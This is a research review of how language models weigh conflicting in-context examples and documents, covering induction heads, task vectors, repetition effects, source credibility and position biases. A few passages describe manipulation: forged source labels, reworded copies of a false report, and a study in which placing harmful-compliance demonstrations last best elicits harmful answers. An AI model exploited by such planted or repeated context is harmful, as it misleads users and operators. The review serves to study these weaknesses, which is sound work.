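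Halawi and colleagues made all the examples wrong, rather than just one, by consistently swapping the classes' labels. They tested 11 models on 14 classification datasets. In the early layers, predictions were about equally accurate with right and wrong labels. The accuracies then diverged at what they call a "critical layer". For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, removing everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered it by only 1.5 points with right labels. They call this harmful effect of the later layers "overthinking". In GPT-NeoX, a larger model, the same change raised accuracy by less than one point.

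They then searched for "false induction heads", which attend to the labels of earlier examples from the query's own class and make those labels more likely. Switching off five of these heads in GPT-J, about 1% of its total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right labels and prompts with wrong ones, averaged over the 14 datasets. They chose the five using only a toy dataset, so the heads were not specific to one task. When only half of the labels were wrong, which is closer to a conflict between examples, switching off the same heads closed 15% of the gap on average and widened it on some datasets.

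This result looks much stronger than the one from Jiao and colleagues, but the models could already tell a positive review from a negative one, so removing the heads that copied bad labels left them with a good answer. When Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" on a film-review task, stopping early no longer gave accuracy above chance. In a task with a hidden operator, or in a refund log that is the only record of a shop's practices, the model has no earlier answer to use and has to resolve the conflict from the examples themselves.

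### Weighing rules or copying neighbours

Induction heads suggest that a model may use less computation than Bayesian updating would require, by finding the earlier item that best matches the present one and repeating what came after it. When demonstrations conflict, a model that weighs rules should follow the seven referrals over the one approval, but a model that copies might follow the approval if that case looks most like the new request.

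In 2026 this became a dispute over a 2025 experiment by Park and colleagues. They placed 16 unrelated words on a 4×4 grid, generated a list by moving at random between neighbouring words, and gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B. After about 1,000 words, the model put around 90% of its probability on neighbours of the last word. Its internal representations of the words had also come to match the grid's layout. Park and colleagues inferred that the model had learned the grid and was using it to predict the next word.

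Arditi (2026) replied in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that no map is needed. Every pair of consecutive words in the walk is a valid step, so a model that repeats earlier pairs will always be right. Switching off the top 32 induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the top 32 previous-token heads cut it to 0.30. With 32 random heads off, it stayed near 0.85. Arditi also argued that the map is a by-product of copying. Previous-token heads mix each word's representation with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour on the grid. When Arditi took 16 random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours, a recognisable grid appeared after one step.

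*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) tested whether the geometric by-product contributes to the model's accuracy. Deleting the three dimensions that held most of the grid lowered accuracy from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random dimensions changed nothing. Removing 32 copying heads lowered accuracy to 28%, and removing both the grid dimensions and the heads lowered it to 20%, barely above the chance level of 18.8%. So the model uses the geometry, but relies mostly on copying heads.

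A model may contain a structure without being able to use it for something else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave similar walks to four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models continued a walk well when it ran straight on from their own text, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new turn, even though the internal map was just as clear. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert". The same doubt applies to the two operators that probes found in the middle layers.

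In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a conflict between demonstrations. They interleaved walks on two maps, a grid and a ring, that used the same 16 words. When the mixture was even, they recovered both maps from separate sets of dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity. They argue that copying would have produced a single blend, but they report no simulation like Arditi's on the mixed walks, which would have tested this directly. The model also took longer to settle on the grid as the ring's share of the text grew, which seems compatible with copying because there were fewer grid steps to copy.

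They offer two kinds of causal evidence, one much stronger than the other. In activation patching, they took the model's internal state at the last word of a walk on one map and inserted it into a run on the other map that ended on the same word. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16 and 0.987 at layer 30, where 1 means the preference for the first map transferred completely. But the model has only 32 layers and predicts from that one position, so a swap at layer 30 would carry the answer across however the model had computed it. The swap also made the model favour word links that the receiving prompt had never shown, but the prompt that supplied the state had very probably shown them.

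Steering provides better evidence. The researchers averaged the difference between the model's internal states on grid walks and on ring walks, then added that direction to new ring walks. This shifted predictions 0.449 of the way towards the grid, against 0.019 for a random direction of the same size and −0.006 for one computed from shuffled labels. The effect is hard to explain as copying alone, because an average over a thousand walks on each map doesn't record any one walk's steps. But the shift was less than half of the full effect, and the direction did poorly at promoting particular links that the prompt had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that belief and copying operate together, which is probably right, at least for this task and this model.

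### Task vectors

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, offer a reason why both mechanisms would exist. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences from known sources, such as rolls of differently loaded dice, so that they could calculate the correct Bayesian belief at every step. A task vector, in their definition, is the model's average internal state on one task minus its average over all tasks, after a long context. Partway through a sequence, the internal state was approximately:

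state ≈ overall average + Σ β_k θ_k + a part for the current token

Here θ_k is the vector for task k, and the weights β_k are never negative and add up to 1. As the context grew, the weights closely followed the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks. Setting the weights by hand moved the output towards the matching mixture of predictions, so the vectors causally affected the output.

This worked for tasks from training. For unfamiliar tasks, models trained on enough different tasks relied on running statistics of the context, such as how often one token had followed another, which is much closer to what an induction head does. They kept these statistics in dimensions almost perpendicular to the task vectors. Yan and colleagues separated the two mechanisms by deleting each set of dimensions in turn. For the dice, deleting the task-vector dimensions removed more than the entire benefit of context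 on familiar tasks, but only 12% of it on unfamiliar ones. Deleting the other set removed 4% of the benefit on familiar tasks and 96% on unfamiliar ones.

If large models divide the work as the small networks did, how they resolve a conflict between examples would depend on the rule. Addition is familiar from training, so a conflict between adding and subtracting could be between two stored tasks. An invented word for purple is new, so the model would have to look it up in the examples. This is speculation, because the deletions were all done in small, purpose-built networks. Yan and colleagues observed similar geometry in 12 pretrained models of up to 8 billion parameters, but did no deletions in them. They also revisited the persona experiment of Bigelow and colleagues, which had no conflicting examples. The weight on the correct one of three personas rose from a third to 0.95 over 128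 statements.

Other work suggests that copying matters less in ordinary few-shot tasks than in grid walks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the demonstrated task. Adding such a summary for antonyms to a model's activations can make it produce antonyms without any examples. Across 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters, removing function-vector heads badly damaged few-shot accuracy. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads did little more damage than removing random heads. Induction heads do matter for what Olsson and colleagues measured, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change later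 in training.

The two are also less distinct than their names suggest. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that an induction circuit can match contexts approximately and blend several estimates, not just repeat an exact match. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes heads in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that look up labels by the class of the sentence before them, so their "copying" depends on recognising what kind of case each example is. The same models have about two dozen heads that suppress the most recent label. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found, in three Pythia models, that some heads sensitive to the task work against the answer that the examples support. These models have such heads even when every example is correct, so a head that opposes the majority is not necessarily a sign that something has gone wrong.

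*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) may be the most useful of these accounts for explaining conflicts. It finds that each example contributes its own direction to the function vector, that these contributions roughly add, and that attention weights them according to context. A wrong example would then be one term in a sum. If attention gives it little weight, the other examples outweigh it, which the paper suggests is why random labels can do so little harm. If attention gives it a lot of weight, it can count for as much as several examples. Addition doesn't discount duplicates, so unless attention does, five copies of one example would shift the sum about as far as five independent examples.

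## Do repeated examples beat examples from better sources?

Repetition often beats a better source, at least in open models of up to 72 billion parameters. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 such models one table from a government agency and two copies of a conflicting table from a single social media user. On average, every model favoured the user's answer. Some newer models largely ignore exact copies, though rewording the copies can restore the effect. Nearly all of this evidence concerns claims in documents, not demonstrations.

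### What a second report is worth

A majority is evidence if its members learned the facts independently. Three people who each saw an accident are better evidence than one, but three newspapers that reprint one witness's account add nothing to it.

Many real sources fall somewhere in between. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates how much repeated reports should count in a simple model with one yes-or-no fact. A source issues three reports, each with a 65% chance of being right. Three reports that agree count as three independent reports if their errors are independent, and as one if they always err together. The table gives the values in between, and its last column converts them to the probability that the reports are right, starting from even odds.

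| Correlation between reports from one source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Probability that they are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Counting each source once is therefore correct only when its examples are perfect copies, such as five duplicates of one refund approval. Counting five separate approvals by the same careless clerk as one would discard some evidence.

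Copies are common in real documents. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, found that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership and syndication. Their detector looked for similar text and missed all 600 articles they had reworded with language models.

### Paraphrases against separate documents

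Earlier studies didn't separate the number of sources from the amount of text. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, found that models tend to follow the majority, but the majority side usually has both more sources and more text. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, set one document against another, so neither side could have a majority.

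In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) studied larger groups by building GroupQA, a data set of 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 web documents that argue for one answer or the other. Naphade asked four models for an answer, then added up to ten documents that all opposed it. These were either distinct documents or another language model's paraphrases of a single document.

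The paraphrases flipped the answer in 70–77% of cases, depending on the model, and the distinct documents in 63–68%. But a successful flip took an average of 1.67 to 2.24 paraphrases, compared with 1.27 to 1.52 distinct documents. In Llama-3.1-70B, distinct documents worked better when there were only one or two, and paraphrases worked better as more were added.

Part of this gap may come from a shortage of documents. GroupQA averages fewer than five documents on each side of a question, so many questions don't have ten distinct opposing documents, while a model can paraphrase one document as many times as needed. If the lists of distinct documents were shorter as a result, their flip rate would be lower even if each document had as much influence as a paraphrase.

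The test also included no document supporting the model's original answer. Naphade ran another version that started with one document on each side, which is closer to a conflict between examples. Answers flipped much less often, and in Llama-3.1-70B the distinct documents kept more of their influence than the paraphrases did. Some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases in certain cases. An opposing document therefore seems to protect somewhat against repetition, but not reliably.

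Repetition also seems to change answers more than it improves them. Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave models up to five copies of a helpful document, five rewordings of it, or five helpful documents of different kinds. The copies and rewordings barely improved accuracy, while the varied documents improved it a lot.

Naphade reports that larger models' answers are harder to shift, but the evidence is weak. Naphade gives an average shift of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, about a tenth of the figure for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. But that is almost exactly the change in Llama's average probability of "yes", from 0.681 to 0.688, and shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out in that average. The same model changed its answer on 12.1% of the questions. Naphade's curve for ten Llama and Qwen models implies a much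 gentler decline with size, from a shift of 0.18 at one billion parameters to about 0.12 at 70 billion.

### Which sources models favour

Naphade removed all information about where the documents came from, whereas Schuster and colleagues kept the text constant and changed the source. They made 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional entities such as people, buildings and products. The tables in each pair differ in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and both versions are equally plausible. The model has to choose between them, and it can't rely on what it learned in training because everything is invented.

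Their measure of source preference is the change in the model's answer when the sources appear:

source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. If the probability rises to 0.62 when A comes from a civil registry and B from a social media user, the preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues ran every pair in both orders so that any bias toward the first table would cancel out.

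All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one labelled "No source available". Among types of source, they favoured governments, then newspapers, then individuals (social media users and named people). Eleven of the 13 ranked both governments and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. The circulation preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so it wasn't just a preference for big numbers.

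The source of a claim also affects how newer models respond to it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that each model had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it was the user's own belief. They also followed it more often as the source's stated record of accuracy improved.

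The prompt was those models' only evidence of who the source was. An answer returned by a lookup tool was especially persuasive, but for most of the models, a user's report that the tool had returned it was nearly as persuasive. An attacker can therefore exploit a model's preference for good sources by writing a convincing source label.

### One extra copy

Schuster and colleagues tested what could overturn the ranking by putting a government agency, the most favoured source, against social media users, the least favoured. They varied the number of users and the number of tables separately. In the results below, the shift is the average change in source preference, in percentage points, compared with one table on each side.

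| Users who support the answer | Tables that contain it | Average shift | Answer the models favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 33.9 | The users' |
| 2 | 1, with both names in its heading | 6.2 | The government's |
| 1 | 2, identical | 30.0 | The user's |

Adding a second table reversed the preference even without a second user. Adding only a second user had little effect. So most of the apparent majority-following here is a response to repeated text, and two copies against one were enough to cause it.

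Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a source, which suggests that the government label still weakened this effect. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition also reduced it, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better in the one small model that Schuster and colleagues tried it on.

Splitting one document into several records can also give the answer it supports more weight. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, took 160 words from a single document and presented them, in the same order, as either one record or four. In four open models, splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Much of this gain may have come from the extra headers and separators, because it was only 0.6 to 13 points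 when both versions had the same number of record slots.

The effect also varies by model. Liu and colleagues wrote four product texts that all restated one marketing brief, then presented them either as four separate records or as one combined record. Splitting them raised the probability of the favoured answer by 10 to 27 points in three models and lowered it by 4 points in Mistral-7B. Retrieval systems routinely split long documents into pieces, and these results suggest that splitting alone can change how much a document influences a model's answer.

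### What models report and what moves them

Schuster and colleagues compared the 13 models' stated ratings of source credibility with their behaviour on 15 contrasts between sources, giving 195 cases. In 139 of them, the ratings favoured the same source as the behaviour, but more strongly. In 38, they favoured the other source. Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, for example, favoured young people over old people when resolving conflicts, but rated old people as more credible. The models also agreed with one another more in their ratings than in their behaviour, so ratings alone would overstate how similarly they behave.

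Asking a model which document most influenced its answer works no better. Naphade gave Llama-3.1-70B all the documents for each of 200 questions and asked which one would change its answer most if removed, then tested this by removing each document in turn. The model named the right one on only 26% of questions. Guessing among nine documents would succeed about 11% of the time, so the model's reports contain some information but are too unreliable for auditing an answer. The score may slightly understate the model's ability, because if no single document matters much, small fluctuations determine which one has the largest effect.

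A model may also judge information correctly but not use that judgement in its answer. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, had models check a proposed answer in one trial and use it in another. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer still adopted it 93–100% of the time. This may be why telling a model to consider credibility helps less than one would hope.

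Most models also answer when they should decline. When neither table has a source and both values are equally plausible, nothing in the input favours either one. Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, but eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than 50% (59.4%). Naming the sources made little difference in most models.

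This seems to depend more on training than on ability. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether four open models refused when the retrieved documents couldn't support an answer. They scored the models out of 1 using F1, which penalises both needless and missed refusals. No model scored above 0.429 before training. After the models were trained to judge each document and identify the type of conflict before answering, they all scored at least 0.826.

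### Why repetition works

Older experiments suggest why a second table would matter more than a second name. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the input of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, and the probability that "A" would follow "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. In every model they tried, repeating a sentence ten times made it much more probable, even when it was a string of random words.

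They then looked for the smallest unit that produces this effect. They kept two tokens (words or pieces of words) the same in every repetition and replaced everything else with random tokens. The more often the pair was repeated, the more likely the model was to produce the second token after the first. Several repetitions raised this probability from about 0 to 0.4 when the tokens were adjacent and to about 0.2 when they were apart, where the distance between them hardly mattered.

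Yan and colleagues trace this to patterns in ordinary text. In Wikipedia, the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. A model trained on such text learns to predict this repetition, which helps it continue an article but is harmful when someone has pasted the same claim into its input three times.

The explanation fits the table experiment well, because a second copy of the table repeats the link between "date of birth" and a particular date, while a second name in the heading repeats nothing. It fits GroupQA less well, because the paraphrases changed most of the wording, though they presumably kept the key terms.

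### Do newer models discount copies?

Metales and colleagues separated copying, wording and the number of outlets more carefully than earlier studies had. They showed four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. Without reports, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The table gives the share accepted when the models saw reports. For the final column, the models also saw a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

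| Model | One report | Three copies, three outlets | Three copies, one outlet | Three wordings, three outlets | Three copies, three outlets, with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two small models treated copies from different outlets as confirmation, even when the note contradicted this. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, copies hardly mattered because one report was nearly always enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the careful reader. Exact copies didn't significantly raise its acceptance rate, but three different wordings raised it to 100%, which repeated words can't explain. The model may treat varied wording as a sign of separate reporting. That inference is reasonable when sources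 are honest, but an attacker can easily vary the wording of a single false report.

Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have taken the note as a warning, rather than just counting the copies as one source. With one report and no note, it accepted 64% of the claims, so it should have stayed near that figure if it were only counting sources. With the note, it accepted none, and it also rejected all the true claims about invented people.

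More copies don't always help, either. With ten copies instead of three, acceptance fell from 0.71 to 0.44 in Llama 3.2 and from 0.90 to 0.50 in phi4, although some of phi4's drop came from answers that ran past the length limit.

The Llama 3.2 row, where three copies from one outlet had no effect, also conflicts with the table experiment, in which the same 3-billion-parameter model favoured an answer that a single user had posted twice. This is most likely because Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two answers, so a slight preference could decide the result, while Metales and colleagues let it reject the claim. A retrieval system that must always answer is more like Schuster and colleagues' setup.

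Results from other recent tests conflict in a similar way. Kawada and Kellis found that most of their twelve models strongly discount exact repetitions. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, showed four models a simulated social media feed and had them rate repeated and new statements. Gemma-3-4b rated the repeated statements as truer, while GPT-5-nano was mildly sceptical of them.

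Shao and colleagues tested the newest models of any study here, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on the simple world described earlier. The prompt stated how reliable and how correlated the reports were, and some versions also told the model to count each source once. When reports from the same source had independent errors, both models were almost exactly right without that instruction. Adding it made their answers worse, because they followed it almost perfectly and so discarded good evidence. The instruction also hurt the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 when the reports were independent, but helped it when they were perfect copies.

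These models can do the arithmetic when given the numbers, but retrieved documents rarely come with a figure for how correlated they are. Telling a model to ignore all repetition will also be wrong whenever the repeated reports are partly independent.

### From documents to demonstrations

Some direct evidence from demonstrations supports the repetition effect. Yan and colleagues (2023) gave models five solved multiple-choice questions, with the options rearranged so that the correct answer was always D. On new questions whose answer was D, accuracy was 77%, compared with 60% after a balanced set of examples. On the other new questions, accuracy was 58%, compared with 64% after the balanced set. The solved questions were all different, so this didn't test duplicate examples, but repeating the letter changed the models' answers even though it carried no information about the subject.

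There is less reason to assume that source preferences carry over from claims to demonstrations. Shapira and colleagues zeroed 1,000 weights that helped two small open models defer to users' claims. The models then also followed claims from experts, reference works and tools less often. But they learned arbitrary labels from examples as well as before, so following claims and learning from demonstrations seem to depend on partly different mechanisms. A refund agent might therefore respond to five copies of the same approval and largely ignore a label showing that an outsider wrote it, though none of these experiments put source labels on conflicting demonstrations.

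## Does the first or the last example carry more weight?

Neither the first nor the last example carries more weight in general. Models tend to copy the behaviour shown in the last example, but they often follow the first of two conflicting documents. When a value changes many times, they recall the original value more reliably than the current one. These results differ partly because the experiments gave models different tasks, but some of the difference remains unexplained.

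### Two early findings

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few labelled film reviews and asked it to label another. Reordering four examples could move the 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They traced this to two biases, one towards the label that was more common in the examples and one towards the label nearest the end. The second bias could outweigh the first. After three positive examples and then one negative, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. In a separate test of factual recall, it overused the fourth example's answer by 16.1 percentage points and the first example's answer by 8.5 points.

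Following the majority is a mistake in that task because the labels of four reviews are no guide to whether a fifth is positive, but in a refund log the majority is the evidence for how to handle the next request. Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction that does not distinguish between these cases. They adjusted the model's outputs until a meaningless input such as "N/A" received every label with equal probability, which raised average accuracy by up to 30 points. In the refund agent, the same adjustment would cancel the effect of the seven-to-one majority for sending requests to a manager.

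In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu et al. (2023) gave models 10, 20 or 30 short passages, exactly one of which contained the answer to a question. Accuracy was highest when that passage came first or last, and lowest when it was in the middle. With 20 or 30 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy at the worst positions was below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages.

That U-shaped curve became the standard account of position effects, but later studies haven't always found it. *HELMET* (2024), a set of tests with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best with material nearest the end of the input. *Lost at the End* (2026) found the opposite in systems that answer questions about images using retrieved documents. Accuracy was 45.2% with the right document first, 32.3% with it in the middle and 28.6% with it last. In all three studies, the model had to find one useful item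 among irrelevant ones. The results show where models overlook information, which is only indirect evidence of which item they follow when two conflict.

### Asking for the first value or the newest

Psychologists study a closer analogue of conflicting demonstrations by teaching people one association and then replacing it. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapted this test for language models. The model reads a stream of updates, such as "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock", with 46 categories mixed together and between 3 and 400 values for each. It must then give the latest value in every category. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and most wrong answers were earlier values from the right category. Accuracy also fell when Wang and Sun held input length constant. Telling models that most of the earlier values were outdated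 helped only a little.

*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) tested recall of the first value as well as the newest. It gave 39 models the same kind of stream, with up to 300 values in each of 46 categories, and asked for one or the other. Average accuracy on the newest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value also started at 94%, was 96% with 50 values, and fell to 25% with 300.

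To compare models, they calculated an endurance score for each question, the area under the accuracy curve on a logarithmic scale:

score = ∫ A(N) d log₁₀(N + 1), from N = 3 to N = 300

Here A(N) is the percentage of correct answers with N values per category, so a perfect model scores about 188. OpenAI's o1 scored 186.4 on first values and 22.0 on newest values, a ratio of 8.5. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178.4 and 170.3, a ratio of only 1.05. These ratios compare scores, not accuracies. Llama-3.2-1B had an even larger gap than o1, scoring 126.1 and 1.0. A few entries are hard to believe. For example, Llama-3.2-3B is reported to have got no first values right with three values per category but 76% right with 300. But all 39 models did better on first values, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on any one model.

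Chattaraj and Raj call this a primacy bias. It shows that models recall the first value more reliably than the newest, but not that they tend to give the first value when asked for the newest. With three values per category, the wrong answers did lean towards the first, but as the number of values grew, they came from all over the stream, with an average position near the middle.

The layout may also make first values easier to find. All 46 categories receive their initial values before the updates begin, so these values sit together at the top. If the updates come in random order, the final values will be spread among older ones over about the last 200 lines, and the model has to check that no later line replaces the value it has found. Wang and Sun's results suggest that this mixing affects accuracy. When they put the updates in strictly sequential order, accuracy stayed nearly perfect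 up to a threshold that differed by model, then collapsed.

### The newest value and the last mention

In ordinary text, people mention old facts again after those facts have changed. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,200 dialogues in which a user updates preferences about meals, music and ways of learning. The user might choose visual materials, switch to reading, and mention visual materials again just before the question, so the last preference mentioned is not the current one.

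When an old value of a preference was repeated near the question, Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value in 75.5–94.5% of dialogues, depending on where the updates to other preferences were. Without the repeat, it answered with an old value in about 16%. So the last mention of a preference can affect the answer more than its last update.

Some of this effect comes from ambiguity. When a user brings up visual materials again, a person could easily think the user had changed their mind. Guo and colleagues therefore reworded the repeated mention to say that it was an earlier choice and no longer current. Answers giving the old value fell from 84.8% to 25.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, and from 19.0% to zero in GPT-4o. When they instead changed only the question, to explain that later mentions of earlier choices are not updates, Qwen did slightly worse.

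To isolate the effect of position, they then took 600 dialogues that already contained the reworded repeat and moved it without changing any message. Qwen gave an old value 14.8% of the time when the repeat was 20 to 32 messages before the question, and 36.7% of the time when it was two to eight messages before. GPT-4o gave no old values in either case. This is the cleanest evidence in the study, and it supports a much smaller effect than the headline figures, and only in Qwen, the weaker of the two models.

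Guo and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which one variable changes several times among unrelated lines. When the variable had eight old values, 44% of Qwen's old-value errors returned the most recent one, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. In the errors they checked this way, no model returned the first value. This conflicts with Chattaraj and Raj's finding that errors leaned toward early values when each category had three values. The results may differ because Chattaraj and Raj's models had to track 46 categories at once rather than one variable, but neither study tested this.

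A simplified attention model in the same paper helps explain why accuracy falls as updates accumulate. Each value has a score s, and the model copies a value with a probability proportional to eˢ. If the current value's score is higher than that of each of k old values by an amount a, then:

log-odds of choosing the current value = a − ln k

With 299 old values, ln k is 5.7, so the current value would need about 300 times as much attention as each old value to reach even odds. Each doubling of k adds 0.69 to ln k, which fits the steady decline on a logarithmic scale. But the same dilution should affect the first value, so it doesn't explain why that value was easier to recall.

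Newer models can usually report the latest value of a variable that has simply been overwritten. When a variable had 256 old values, GPT-4o returned one of them in 32 of 36 cases even with brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still often fail when the operations in a log depend on one another. After 2,048 such operations in a warehouse or software-release log, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18, though nine of Opus's failures were due to the output limit. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given a snapshot of the final state.

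Restating the current value just before the question can help the weaker models. It raised accuracy from 16% to 99% in Qwen2.5-3B, but only from 42% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Two documents that disagree

In the preference dialogues, the right answer depends on order, but when two undated documents disagree about a fact, their order shouldn't matter.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested six open models on 920 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether vaping is harmful. Each question came with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it. All six models did better with the correct page first, averaging 82.5% accuracy, compared with 71.4% when it came second. The gap was 19 points in Phi-4 and only two in Qwen3.5-9B, but reversing the pages still changed at least 11.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers. Most of those changes cancelled out,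 so a small average gap can hide many answers that depend on the order.

Naphade found a weaker preference for the first document in GroupQA, a collection of contested questions. Given one document on each side, models were more likely to keep their original answer when the document supporting it came first. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference was 3.5%. The documents had no dates, so nothing marked either one as more recent. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found a similar tendency in summaries of several news articles, which were closer in meaning to the first article than to the others.

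*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured these effects in Google's Gemma 4 and found that a source's description moved the answer about four times as far as its position did. The position effect varied at least fivefold with the wording of the headers and the amount of text the documents shared. A developer therefore can't measure the advantage of going first in one prompt template and assume that it applies to another.

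Whether the first or the last item has more influence can also vary. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) tested models on images or recordings that contradicted a written description. The image or recording had more influence when it came last, and much of that advantage remained when the prompt told the model to trust it. Swapping the order of two conflicting texts had effects ranging from −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points across six combinations, with no consistent direction.

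### Examples that support different rules

The evidence mostly suggests that the last demonstrations carry more weight. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) combined harmless examples with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then made a new harmful request. In every susceptible model, the harmful examples worked best immediately before the new request. They were less effective when harmless examples came last, wherever the harmful ones appeared. This is one of the few tests that changes the order of demonstrations of different behaviours while keeping their number constant.

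The recency effect also seems to depend on the model's prior knowledge. *Task Schema and Binding* (2025) tested 24 example orders for each of eight types of task and found recency effects 43% stronger where the model had little prior knowledge. A model has little prior knowledge of a shop's refund habits.

Models don't always favour the last example, however. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* found that removing the heads that suppress the latest label biased models towards that label. A model's behaviour can therefore reflect a balance between favouring and suppressing the latest label, and this balance may differ between models.

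Early examples also keep some influence after the rule has changed. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict the values of linear and quadratic functions from examples. They then gave the models up to 20 examples of a linear function, followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, and asked for the next quadratic value. Predictions got worse as the number of linear examples increased. Adding quadratic examples improved them, but by less with each example.

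These networks were never trained on inputs that switch functions partway through, so they would be expected to treat all the examples as evidence about one function. The result shows that old examples still count, but not that they count more than new ones. Training also seems to matter, since networks trained first on linear functions and then on quadratic ones recovered fastest, while those trained on a random mixture were the least robust.

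*Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (Cobbina and Zhou, 2025) is only partly relevant to this question, because it moved a whole block of five examples rather than changing the order within it. Across ten open models and eight tasks, the block generally worked best at the start of the system prompt. Placing it after the user's question changed more than 30% of answers on question-answering tasks without making them more accurate. One exception was Llama3 70B on school mathematics problems, where the share of improved answers rose from 21.5% with the block at the very start to 88% with it at the very end.

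The five examples never contradicted one another, so the study doesn't show which of two conflicting examples a model would follow. It does suggest that a developer's examples in the system prompt may have an advantage over cases that a search adds later, though it didn't test one against the other.

### Does the task explain the difference?

These results may be compatible if an example's position has a different effect when a model looks up a value, infers a rule or reaches a verdict. The table groups the main experiments by these three tasks.

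| Source | Task | Question to the model | Models | Which end won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Look-up | What does the one relevant passage answer? | Open and closed models of 2023 | Both ends |
| Chattaraj and Raj | Look-up | What was the first value, or what is the newest? | 39 models, 1B parameters and up | First was easier to recall |
| Guo and colleagues | Look-up | What is the current value? | Mainly Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o | Late mentions, in Qwen |
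| Zhao and colleagues | Rule | Which label fits this review? | GPT-3 | Last |
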